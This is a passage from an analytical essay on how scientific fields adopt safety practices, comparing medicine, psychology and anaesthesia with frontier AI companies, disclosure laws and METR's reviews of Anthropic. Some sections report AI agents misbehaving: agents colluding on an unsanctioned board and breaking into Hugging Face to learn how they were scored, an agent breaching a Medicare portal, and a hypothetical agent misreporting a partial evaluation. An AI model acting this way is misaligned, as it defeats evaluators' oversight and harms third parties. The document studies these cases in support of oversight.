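A safety practice is a way of working, so cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history, is a closer comparison than the theories of evolution and plate tectonics. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) again found that age had only a weak influence on acceptance.

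Some evidence supports Planck's view. A large study in *Science*, *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (Cui, Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that scientists in all fields rely more on older ideas and references as their careers progress. This could slow the spread of a new method if researchers learn methods mainly from what they read. But researchers who cite old papers can still register a trial when a journal asks them to.

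Machine learning itself recently went through a large change of method. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did far better than its rivals at recognising images, and deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, soon displaced older statistical methods. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in the decade before the change. They scored from 0 to 100 how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones.

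Researchers changed direction less when they had recently published a lot or were working with long-standing co-authors. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with about 3.2 more points of similarity to their earlier work. Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful scientists adapted more slowly, but this is mostly true when success is measured by number of papers. Researchers at the 90th percentile for citations scored only 0.6 points higher on similarity than those at the 50th.

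Staying put may have been a reasonable choice. After 2012, researchers with a similarity score ten points higher published 0.28 more papers a year, but their citation rank was 1.8 percentile points lower. The difference in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, so researchers who switched early tended to publish less immediately and be cited more only later. These are correlations, and when Bao and colleagues compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, the difference in citations was small enough to be due to chance.

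This suggests that researchers in a busy laboratory with a productive routine may be harder to persuade to adopt safety practices than an old professor. Those who publish fastest give up the most papers when they spend a month on safety evaluations.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's claim almost literally. Among 12,935 elite American life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

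For each paper that a dead star had led in the last five years of life, they then used a search algorithm to find the articles most similar in content, and treated these as a small subfield. This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields around papers by stars who were still alive. Each comparison paper had appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations, and its leader was within five years of the dead star's age.

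After a death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The co-authors had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so the increase outweighs the fall:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ 5.4%

Azoulay and colleagues directly estimated the overall change at 5.2%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The shift from co-authors to others is much clearer, and it grew over the following years.

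Most of the people who moved in were established scientists from other subfields, and few were beginners or the star's old rivals. The newcomers worked on the central questions of the star's subfield, but they drew on more recent research and mostly did not build on the star's papers. Their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. They did not publish more in total, so they had shifted effort from other work.

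This supports only part of Planck's claim. Losing a dominant figure did open a subfield to new ideas, but those ideas didn't come from a new generation. The deaths of the oldest star scientists also had little clear effect, though we would expect a large one if ageing scientists were holding their subfields back.

### Did the stars keep outsiders out?

Very few of the stars were in a position to block outsiders' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and only three edited journals. The influx of outsiders came mostly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent.

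The star's former collaborators may have kept some outsiders out. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where those collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the funding, but many of these differences could be due to chance. Other evidence also suggests that grants hold back new ideas more than journals do. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers did not substantially disfavour novel papers and that editors liked them. It also cites research showing that funding competitions tend to select against novelty.

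This doesn't show that deaths improve a field's methods. Azoulay and colleagues measured what scientists wrote about, whom they cited and who cited them. They did not check whether the newcomers shared their data or assigned animals to groups at random, and newcomers can bring new ideas to a subfield while using the same poor methods. The deterrent also works differently for a safety practice, because a researcher can add a safety evaluation to her own work without competing with a star on the star's topic.

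Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to companies, where market demand influences which problems researchers work on. We should therefore be wary of applying them to frontier AI developers.

### Do students adopt reforms first?

Psychology's reformers had good reason to expect more from young researchers, since many of the reformers were early in their careers themselves. Brohmer and Hoffmann (2025), in *The struggle to make transparency mainstream*, checked this by reading 91 doctoral theses from two psychology departments in German-speaking countries. They looked for a preregistration, open data and open materials for each of the 379 studies in the theses, and counted a practice only if the link worked.

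The average study used about 10% of the practices open to it in 2018 and 36% in 2022. Brohmer and Hoffmann call this slow and estimate that uptake would pass 90% in the 2030s if it kept rising linearly. The 2022 figure is still well above that for published psychology, where average use of the same three practices was about 12% in Hardwicke's sample of 2022 papers.

Youth is only one possible reason for that gap. Both departments had open science groups and guidelines on managing data, and the thesis count left out practices that a study could not have used, such as sharing data too sensitive to publish. Adoption also varied among the students. Of the 91 students, 36 used none of the practices in any study, and only 9 used them in more than half of their studies.

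Brohmer and Hoffmann chose the departments because one was supposed to be ahead in open science. A representative of its open science group believed that most or all researchers there used open practices, while the representative of the other department's group put the share at up to half. The theses showed no overall difference between the departments. Campaigners may overestimate how many colleagues use open practices because they meet the ones who come to their events.

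Students look less advanced in other studies. For *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* (2026), Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues examined 300 theses finished between 2017 and 2020 at Tilburg University, which is well known for research on psychology's methods. Only 11 (3.7%) mentioned a preregistration, and only 6 linked to it. In the survey by Ferguson and colleagues, which covered several social sciences, doctoral students reported using open practices about 20% less than published authors did. Part of that difference is opportunity, because researchers who have run more studies have had more chances to preregister one.

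Together, these studies suggest that students adopt reforms sooner where the reforms are already visible, but the difference is too small for them to reform a field on their own.

### Why a willing student may hold back

The Tilburg students did better than published authors in other ways. Their median sample was 214 people, compared with 62 in a survey of published articles. Half reported no support for their main hypothesis, whereas ordinary psychology articles almost always report success. Students may have been more candid because a master's thesis can pass whatever the result.

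Doctoral researchers may report their work less candidly in a journal than to a thesis committee. Augusteijn and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of doctoral dissertations with the journal articles based on them. Between the two versions, authors dropped or reversed hypotheses and altered data, and the ratio of supported to unsupported hypotheses more than doubled. Co-authors and reviewers may have asked for some of these changes.

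Supervisors did not seem to reward good practice either. At Tilburg, Augusteijn and colleagues found no detectable relationship between grades and preregistration, sample size or any other practice they coded. The finding is weak for preregistration, since 11 theses are too few to reveal anything except a large effect. Still, older students would probably have told younger ones that the extra work wouldn't raise their grades.

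Brohmer and Hoffmann also surveyed the former doctoral students. Those who had thought open practices important or easy to fit into their work had used them more. Encouragement from supervisors, colleagues and the department had no clear direct effect. But students with encouraging supervisors reported less difficulty, so a supervisor may help by allowing time for the work. Only 59 theses had a matching survey response, and people were recalling their attitudes years later, so the details could easily be wrong.

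A doctoral student depends on a supervisor for a topic, a reference and, in machine learning, often computing time. That dependence can last a long time. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that the average American with a PhD received a first NIH grant as lead researcher at age 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. Someone who plans to work differently once she has her own laboratory may first spend fifteen years learning to work the usual way. By then she will also have formed habits, and habit was the best predictor of open research in the survey by Silverstein and colleagues.

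Hiring committees add to the pressure, because they can count an applicant's papers quickly but have to read them closely to judge how careful the work was. A student can therefore favour a reform, expect her generation to favour it too, and still reasonably wait to adopt it until she has a permanent job.

### How fast do newcomers take over?

Even if no established researcher ever changed, a field would change as people left and others arrived. Suppose a share *d* of its members leaves each year and the whole field grows by a share *g*. After *t* years, the original members make up this share of the field:

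((1 − *d*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*

The numerator is the number of original members who stay each year, and the denominator is the growth of their group. The table shows the remaining share, which belongs to newcomers.

| Growth per year | Leaving per year | Newcomers after 5 years | Newcomers after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 15% | 5% | 62% | 85% |
| 26% | 5% | 76% | 94% |

The top row resembles a settled academic field. If every newcomer adopted a reform and nobody else did, the reform would reach 14% of researchers in five years and 60% in thirty. Generational change is therefore too slow to explain the 2005 surge in trial registration, which took a few months, but it could explain much of the spread of new research designs in economics.

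The 26% in the bottom row is the yearly growth in papers, not researchers, at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. If each researcher also wrote more papers over that decade, the number of researchers grew more slowly, perhaps at about the 15% in the middle row. Longer author lists would raise that estimate. Newcomers also include mid-career physicists and statisticians, who bring habits from their previous fields.

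The 5% figure for leavers is a guess and may be too low. Of the researchers Bao and colleagues studied, 1,398 appear in the data for 2012, but only 791 for 2013 and 588 for 2015. Some of the missing researchers had only skipped a year or sent their work to the new ICLR conference, but many people publish at a leading conference once and never return.

On any of these assumptions, researchers turn over much faster in machine learning than in psychology or medicine. This makes new practices easier to spread through training but also easier to lose, since a practice that today's researchers learned from a scandal or a debate will mean little to people who arrive afterwards.

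Sobchuk and Beheim show how to measure what newcomers contribute. They split a change in a population into the effects of people arriving, people leaving and people changing their ways:

*R* × change in uptake = *i*(*p*ᵢ − *p*) − *e*(*p*ₑ − *p*) + *r* × *c*

Here *p* is uptake at the start, *pᵢ* is uptake among arrivals and *pₑ* is uptake among leavers. The share of arrivals is *i*, of leavers *e* and of stayers *r*, all relative to the original population. The average change in uptake among stayers is *c*, and *R* is the new population divided by the original one.

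In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 10 run safety evaluations. Ten who don't run them leave, and 20 people arrive, half of whom do. Of the 90 who stay, 9 start running them. Arrivals contribute 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.08, departures contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and changes among those who stay contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The field now has 110 people, so dividing the total of 0.18 by *R* = 1.1 gives a rise of about 16 percentage points, from 10% to 26%.

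In this example the departures hardly matter, because most people who stay don't follow the practice either. Sobchuk and Beheim found a weaker form of this pattern in 23,162 English-language works of fiction from 1850 to 1940. Changes in subject matter came more from turnover among writers than from writers changing their subjects, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. Conference papers list their authors, so someone could do the same calculation for code sharing or discussions of harm.

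### Courses and fellowships

If most of the people who will be publishing in five years have not yet entered the field, training newcomers is an obvious way to spread safety practices. Several organisations already run courses and fellowships, but mainly for people who want to specialise in safety.

BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, teaches online courses on AI risk. In *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), it reported that the share of one year's participants working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. MATS, a research programme based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for about ten weeks. Its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) surveyed people from its first four rounds. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment, in a job or independently, and only one person was working on making AI more capable.

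The replies came from 46% of the alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to answer. If none of the others worked on alignment, the share of all alumni doing so would be about 36%. Both programmes also choose applicants who already want to work on safety, and the number of safety jobs was growing at the time, so many participants would have entered the field without help. A programme with more good applicants than places could measure its effect by choosing at random among borderline applicants, then following up both those it accepted and those it rejected.

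The larger limitation of these programmes is that they train specialists, whereas uptake of safety practices depends on what everybody else does. A student who wants to improve video compression is unlikely to apply for a safety fellowship. But she will take an introductory machine learning course, where she could learn to run a basic safety evaluation in the same week that she learns to test a model's accuracy.

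### Senior researchers who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had previously thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. In March 2023, Bengio, then 59, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He moved his research towards safety, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI.

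LeCun, then 62, still argued that fears of human extinction were greatly exaggerated. The three men belong to roughly the same generation and helped to create the same technology, so neither age nor attachment to their life's work explains why only two of them changed their minds.

Sobchuk and Beheim attribute older geologists' openness to plate tectonics to their professional security. Hinton and Bengio had the same security. Neither needed another promotion, and their careers could survive colleagues' disapproval. A doctoral student who said publicly in 2023 that her field might threaten humanity was taking a larger risk.

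Their example may matter because other researchers look to them, as farmers looked to the respected neighbours whom Rogers called early adopters. But a public warning doesn't give other researchers a practice to copy, and it's unclear how many began running safety evaluations because of Hinton's warning.

### When the researcher is an AI agent

AI agents, which are programs built on language models, have recently begun to do machine learning research. They can write code, run experiments and report the results with little supervision. They have no careers to protect, and their behavior depends on their training and instructions, so a laboratory could in principle tell every agent to run a safety evaluation before reporting a result, and all of them could be doing so within a day. When a company replaces one model with another, it replaces all the agents built on the old model at the same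 time.

A new generation of AI agents can also behave worse than the last. In AISI's tests on simulated work, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its agents will keep following a practice after an upgrade, and would have to test for this each time.

Someone needs to check that an agent followed its instructions, for much the same reason that someone needs to check that an author followed a checklist. If an agent ran only the easy part of a safety evaluation but reported that it had finished all of it, a laboratory that read only the report would not notice.

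Some of this checking could be automated, because a laboratory can record the commands an agent runs and compare them with the report. It is harder to tell from a record whether the agent tested thoroughly for a dangerous ability, so specialists would still need to review a sample of the evaluations.

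## Do scandals and laws speed reform, and do they reach researchers inside AI companies?

People who want AI companies to change often hope for a scandal or a law, and medicine's experience with both shows what each can do. A settled field takes decades to replace its members, but medicine's trial registry filled up within months of a 2005 deadline set by journal editors. The editors had announced the deadline during a scandal over hidden drug trials, and Congress passed a law on trial results in 2007.

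### The paroxetine lawsuit

In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. The company sold the antidepressant paroxetine, which many doctors were prescribing to children and teenagers. Spitzer alleged that the company had run at least five trials in young people, published one, and held back evidence that the drug did not help them and might increase suicidal thoughts. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

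The medical editors announced their registration rule in September. The lawsuit had made the purpose of the rule clear, since a doctor who had a list of five trials but found only one published paper would know that four were missing. ClinicalTrials.gov had been running for four years, so the editors could tell researchers where to register. Drummond Rennie, an editor at *JAMA*, called his editorial that month "Trial registration: a great idea switches from ignored to irresistible".

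The lawsuit may only have made the rule come sooner. Researchers had been asking for a register of trials since at least 1986, and the American Medical Association called for one in the same month that Spitzer sued. But after eighteen years of argument, the rule came three months after the lawsuit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Psychology in 2011

Early in 2011 a leading psychology journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist, who reported that people could sense future events. Bem had used his field's normal methods, so readers had to accept either that precognition was real or that those methods could prove almost anything. The journal then turned down a failed replication because it did not publish replications.

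Later that year, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) how easily those methods could mislead. By choosing what to measure, when to stop collecting data and what to adjust for, they got the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. Their simulations showed that four such choices together raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to 61%. Meanwhile, Tilburg University suspended the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had invented data for dozens of papers.

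These affairs started psychology's reform movement, but they did not make its practices routine. Simmons and his colleagues asked authors to disclose their choices, which required no new institution. The Open Science Framework and Registered Reports came one or two years later. No group of leading journals ever set a common date for requiring preregistration, and eleven years after the scandals, 7% of psychology papers had a preregistration.

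### Did it matter that a remedy was ready?

Medicine had worse scandals before 2004, but they led to much less reform. In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, on 95 men who had had heart attacks. Nine of the 48 men taking it died, compared with one of the 47 taking a placebo. The researchers did not publish the results until 1993. By then, many doctors had prescribed similar drugs to heart patients, and a large trial had shown that two of those drugs increased deaths. The case was a strong argument for registering trials, but no general registry existed, and journal editors did not require registration for another decade.

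Economics had a similar delay. In 1986 William Dewald, Jerry Thursby and Richard Anderson reported that errors were common in published economics papers and that many authors could not supply their data. Most journals changed little. In 2003 two economists asked everyone who had published in one issue of the *American Economic Review* for their data and code, and about half did not provide them. The journal soon required authors to post both. Hosting files had become cheap by then, whereas in 1986 a journal would have had to copy and mail disks.

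The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when a pressing problem coincides with a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood, and that these opportunities pass quickly. Advocates who wait until after a scandal to start designing their remedy may therefore be too late.

A ready remedy can't fully explain quick reform, because psychologists had convenient sites for preregistration by 2013 and most still did not use them. Medicine also had a dozen editors who could act together and check a registry in minutes. Hindsight may bias the evidence too, because historians of a reform look for the scandal that came before it, and few people write about scandals that changed nothing. A fair test would list a field's scandals and the remedies that existed at the time before looking at what happened. The four or five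 cases here were chosen because they are well known, so a ready remedy is only a plausible condition for quick reform.

### A law without fines

The editors' rule made researchers register trials but not report their results. Congress added a reporting requirement in 2007. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) describes the requirements. Sponsors of most trials of drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates must register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The law exempts the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors can ask for extensions, including up to two more years while a product awaits approval.

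When a sponsor breaks the law, the FDA first sends a "pre-notice" asking it to comply, and then a formal notice. If the sponsor has not complied within 30 days of the formal notice, the FDA can fine it. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 a day and found no fines in the previous five years. According to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, the FDA has never imposed a fine.

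In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had asked more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, to comply voluntarily. An independent tracker reports a lower figure, 21.5%, probably because it uses a different list of trials covered by the law.

At $10,000 a day, the fine for a trial whose results were one year late would come to $3.65 million. But by April the FDA had issued only 232 pre-notices in thirteen years and eight formal notices (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). Under the earlier model, the expected penalty was very close to zero.

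Yet sponsors had posted results for at least 70% of covered trials. Compliance with NIH's rule that papers be free to read was about as high before NIH began delaying payments, probably for similar reasons. Universities and large companies employ people to keep them within the law, and those people act without waiting for anyone to be fined. Progress has been slow, though. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that, of the first 4,209 trials due to report results under the law's full rules, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all.

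The FDA has trouble enforcing the law partly because of how Congress wrote it. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency, points out that officials have to review each trial's files to decide whether the law applies. NIH's software, by contrast, could match a grant number to a paper automatically. The FDA told the magazine Undark that it chose mass emails because formal action needs a case-by-case review. The FDA does not publicly track compliance, so a team at Oxford's Bennett Institute does so in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which also calculates the fines the government could have collected.

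Reminders should help if the results are missing because someone forgot to report them, but not if a company is hiding bad news. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies for suppressing unfavourable findings. Wicks and Clissold mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it was, and two other lawyers gave Al-Faruque a similar account. These lawyers advise the companies concerned, so they have a reason to prefer the innocent explanation. But it is plausible for universities, where an academic gains little by writing up a failed trial.

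Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, who had recommended the approach to the FDA, expects the emails to bring in hundreds of results, as similar nudges did in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines. The agency has since gone a little beyond reminders. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex were sent noncompliance letters in October.

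### Insurers and anaesthesia

Anaesthetists changed much faster, without a law requiring them to. In 1982 an American television programme warned that thousands of patients a year would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia. In 1985 Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring, which they published in 1986. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards that October.

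Insurance is a popular explanation. Anaesthetists were about 3% of the doctors covered by Harvard's insurer but accounted for about 12% of its payouts. The hospitals owned the insurer, so they paid for their own accidents. Some insurers elsewhere offered discounts to doctors who used the new monitors. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the average American anaesthetist's premium was about 37% lower in 2005 than in 1985, adjusted for inflation.

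The fall in premiums can't explain why doctors adopted the standards, because it mostly came afterwards. Discounts could have helped, but the evidence is mostly the recollections of people involved. A comparison of states or hospitals whose insurers offered a discount with those whose insurers did not would be better evidence. High premiums before 1985 are a more convincing motive, because anaesthetists paid them and safer practice might lower them.

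The effect of the monitoring itself is also uncertain. John Eichhorn, who led the Harvard work, counted ten serious accidents among 757,000 healthy patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. If the risk had not changed, we would expect 2.7 of the eleven accidents in the later period, and there would be one or none by chance about one time in five. A later study of American insurance claims found that deaths and brain damage had been falling as a share of claims since 1975, and the decline appeared unrelated to the spread of two of the main monitors. Accidents had become so rare that no single hospital group could measure a further improvement.

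Doctors accepted the standards anyway. The standards were short, most of the steps were cheap, and a colleague could see at once whether the anaesthetist had left the room. An anaesthetist whose patient died could also expect a lawsuit, whereas most AI developers have had little reason to expect one for harm to strangers.

### What frontier developers disclose

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that twelve leading companies published or updated one in 2025. A practice that hardly existed in early 2023 is therefore now normal among the largest developers.

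Disclosure about the models themselves is much patchier. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 items of information about how they build and release their models, and the average in 2025 was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. By one weighted average, the best-known developers dropped nine points in a year, though the index's researchers also changed many of the items. Six large developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for basic information about the model. None adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model did well on a safety test because it is safe or because it was trained on the questions.

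A high score on the index doesn't mean a company is safe, because many of the items concern topics such as data sources and energy use. A company can also have a framework without having run the tests it describes.

Some companies have since promised more. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its policy, committing to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to give outside reviewers a private version. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat its release of Claude Mythos Preview that month as the most open case available. Government and academic evaluators had examined the model, but Anthropic had redacted key parts of the risk report, and outsiders could not rerun the tests behind its main safety claims.

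### Choices inside a company

A university researcher who wants to run a safety evaluation mostly needs to find the time. An employee of a frontier developer also needs permission to use the model, the chips and the results. Her managers decide whether a bad result delays the release, and they know a delay could help competitors, so even excellent work may have no effect on what the company sells.

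Secrecy also slows the spread of good practice between companies, because they can't see one another's results or how many others have adopted a practice. An engineer at one company often can't tell whether a rival tests for sabotage, let alone how. If each company wrongly believes the others have cut corners on safety, it has an excuse to do the same.

An employee who disagrees with her employer can argue, go public or leave, and the employer has some control over the consequences of each. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes speaking out less risky, but it can't protect someone's friendships at work or her chance of a job at another developer.

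The same control can also spread a practice faster than a conference could. If a chief executive requires a particular test before any model is released, everyone in the company follows the practice from that day. Reformers then have to persuade a few executives instead of thousands of researchers, but they can lose what they have gained if one of those executives reverses the decision.

### The incidents of 2026

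In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main purpose seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

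The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. The test lacked both secure isolation of the agents and monitoring to detect when that isolation failed. Running more safety evaluations would not have prevented this incident and might have caused others like it.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and began to disclose more. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. Publishing these cases is a real change in practice, but OpenAI chose what to publish and when.

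Several people resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Yoshua Bengio then urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

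Bengio's advice could backfire. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers push for safety evaluations, and 10 of them leave. If their replacements have no particular interest in safety, support among the researchers falls from 20% to 10%, even though nobody changed their mind. Departures could still be worthwhile if they slow the company down, or if they alert legislators and the public, as Coxon's seems to have done. The Center for AI Safety reported a surge of public attention to AI risk that month.

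At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. The theory of first-mover disadvantage makes such steps unlikely. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is weak evidence that scandals change behaviour, although he was writing after months of bad publicity for the industry. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

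By Kingdon's account, the summer of 2026 should have been a good time for reform if somebody had a remedy ready. Legislators had one for disclosure, because California's law was already in force and New York's had passed. But there was no accepted standard for isolating agents during tests, so regulators had none to make compulsory.

### What the laws require

The American laws discussed here apply mainly to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newer laws. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

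| Rules | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | State officials receive incident reports; no compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | A state office |
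| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice, published July 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks; send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office; report serious incidents | The AI Office, with outside evaluators in most cases |

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first offence. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lets the AI Office fine general-purpose developers from August 2026. For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, 3% is $300 million, while $1 million is less than an hour's revenue. The American fines will therefore matter mostly through the publicity and legal advice they generate, as with trial results.

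The FDA has to look for offenders among many thousands of trials. The AI laws avoid this problem. New York will have a register of the companies it covers, and there will be few enough for an official to read every framework. But judging whether a test for sabotage was any good takes much more skill than checking whether a clinical trial has posted its results, which an official can do without understanding the drug.

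California's law also makes a developer's voluntary promises binding, because a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. As a side effect, its lawyers have a reason to make those promises vague. The company can still change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and justify any material change within 30 days.

Only Illinois will require every large developer to have an audit, starting in 2028. The European code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Until 2028, most of the evidence on what outside checkers add will come from companies that volunteer. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

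### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviewed several of these reports in 2026. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but pointed out minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research.

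That second report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions. It added that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely, which the report's argument had overlooked. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review was much like a data editor's check of an economist's code, except that the economist needs the editor's approval to publish and Anthropic did not need METR's.

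The August report is a better test, because METR could compare the public version with the private one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the risks from models that help to build their successors. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

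Both statements were accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of the public version would have pictured a number well below 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The distinction mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

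Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so METR's review may not have been the reason. The company could also have faced penalties for misleading investors, which are much larger than California's fines for misleading the public.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also made its own estimate, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal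 model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The difference between the two estimates resembles the gap between what psychologists say they do and what their papers contain, although doing one's own tasks faster is not the same as improving the company's models faster.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it also suits the company's commercial interests. METR could mark where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not show the redacted evidence.

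Anthropic also set different terms for different pieces of work that autumn. METR (2026) describes the terms for its September evaluation, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms for the October work.

| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Company data, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
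| October: review of misalignment risks | The internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part |
| November: review of automated research | The private risk report, extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

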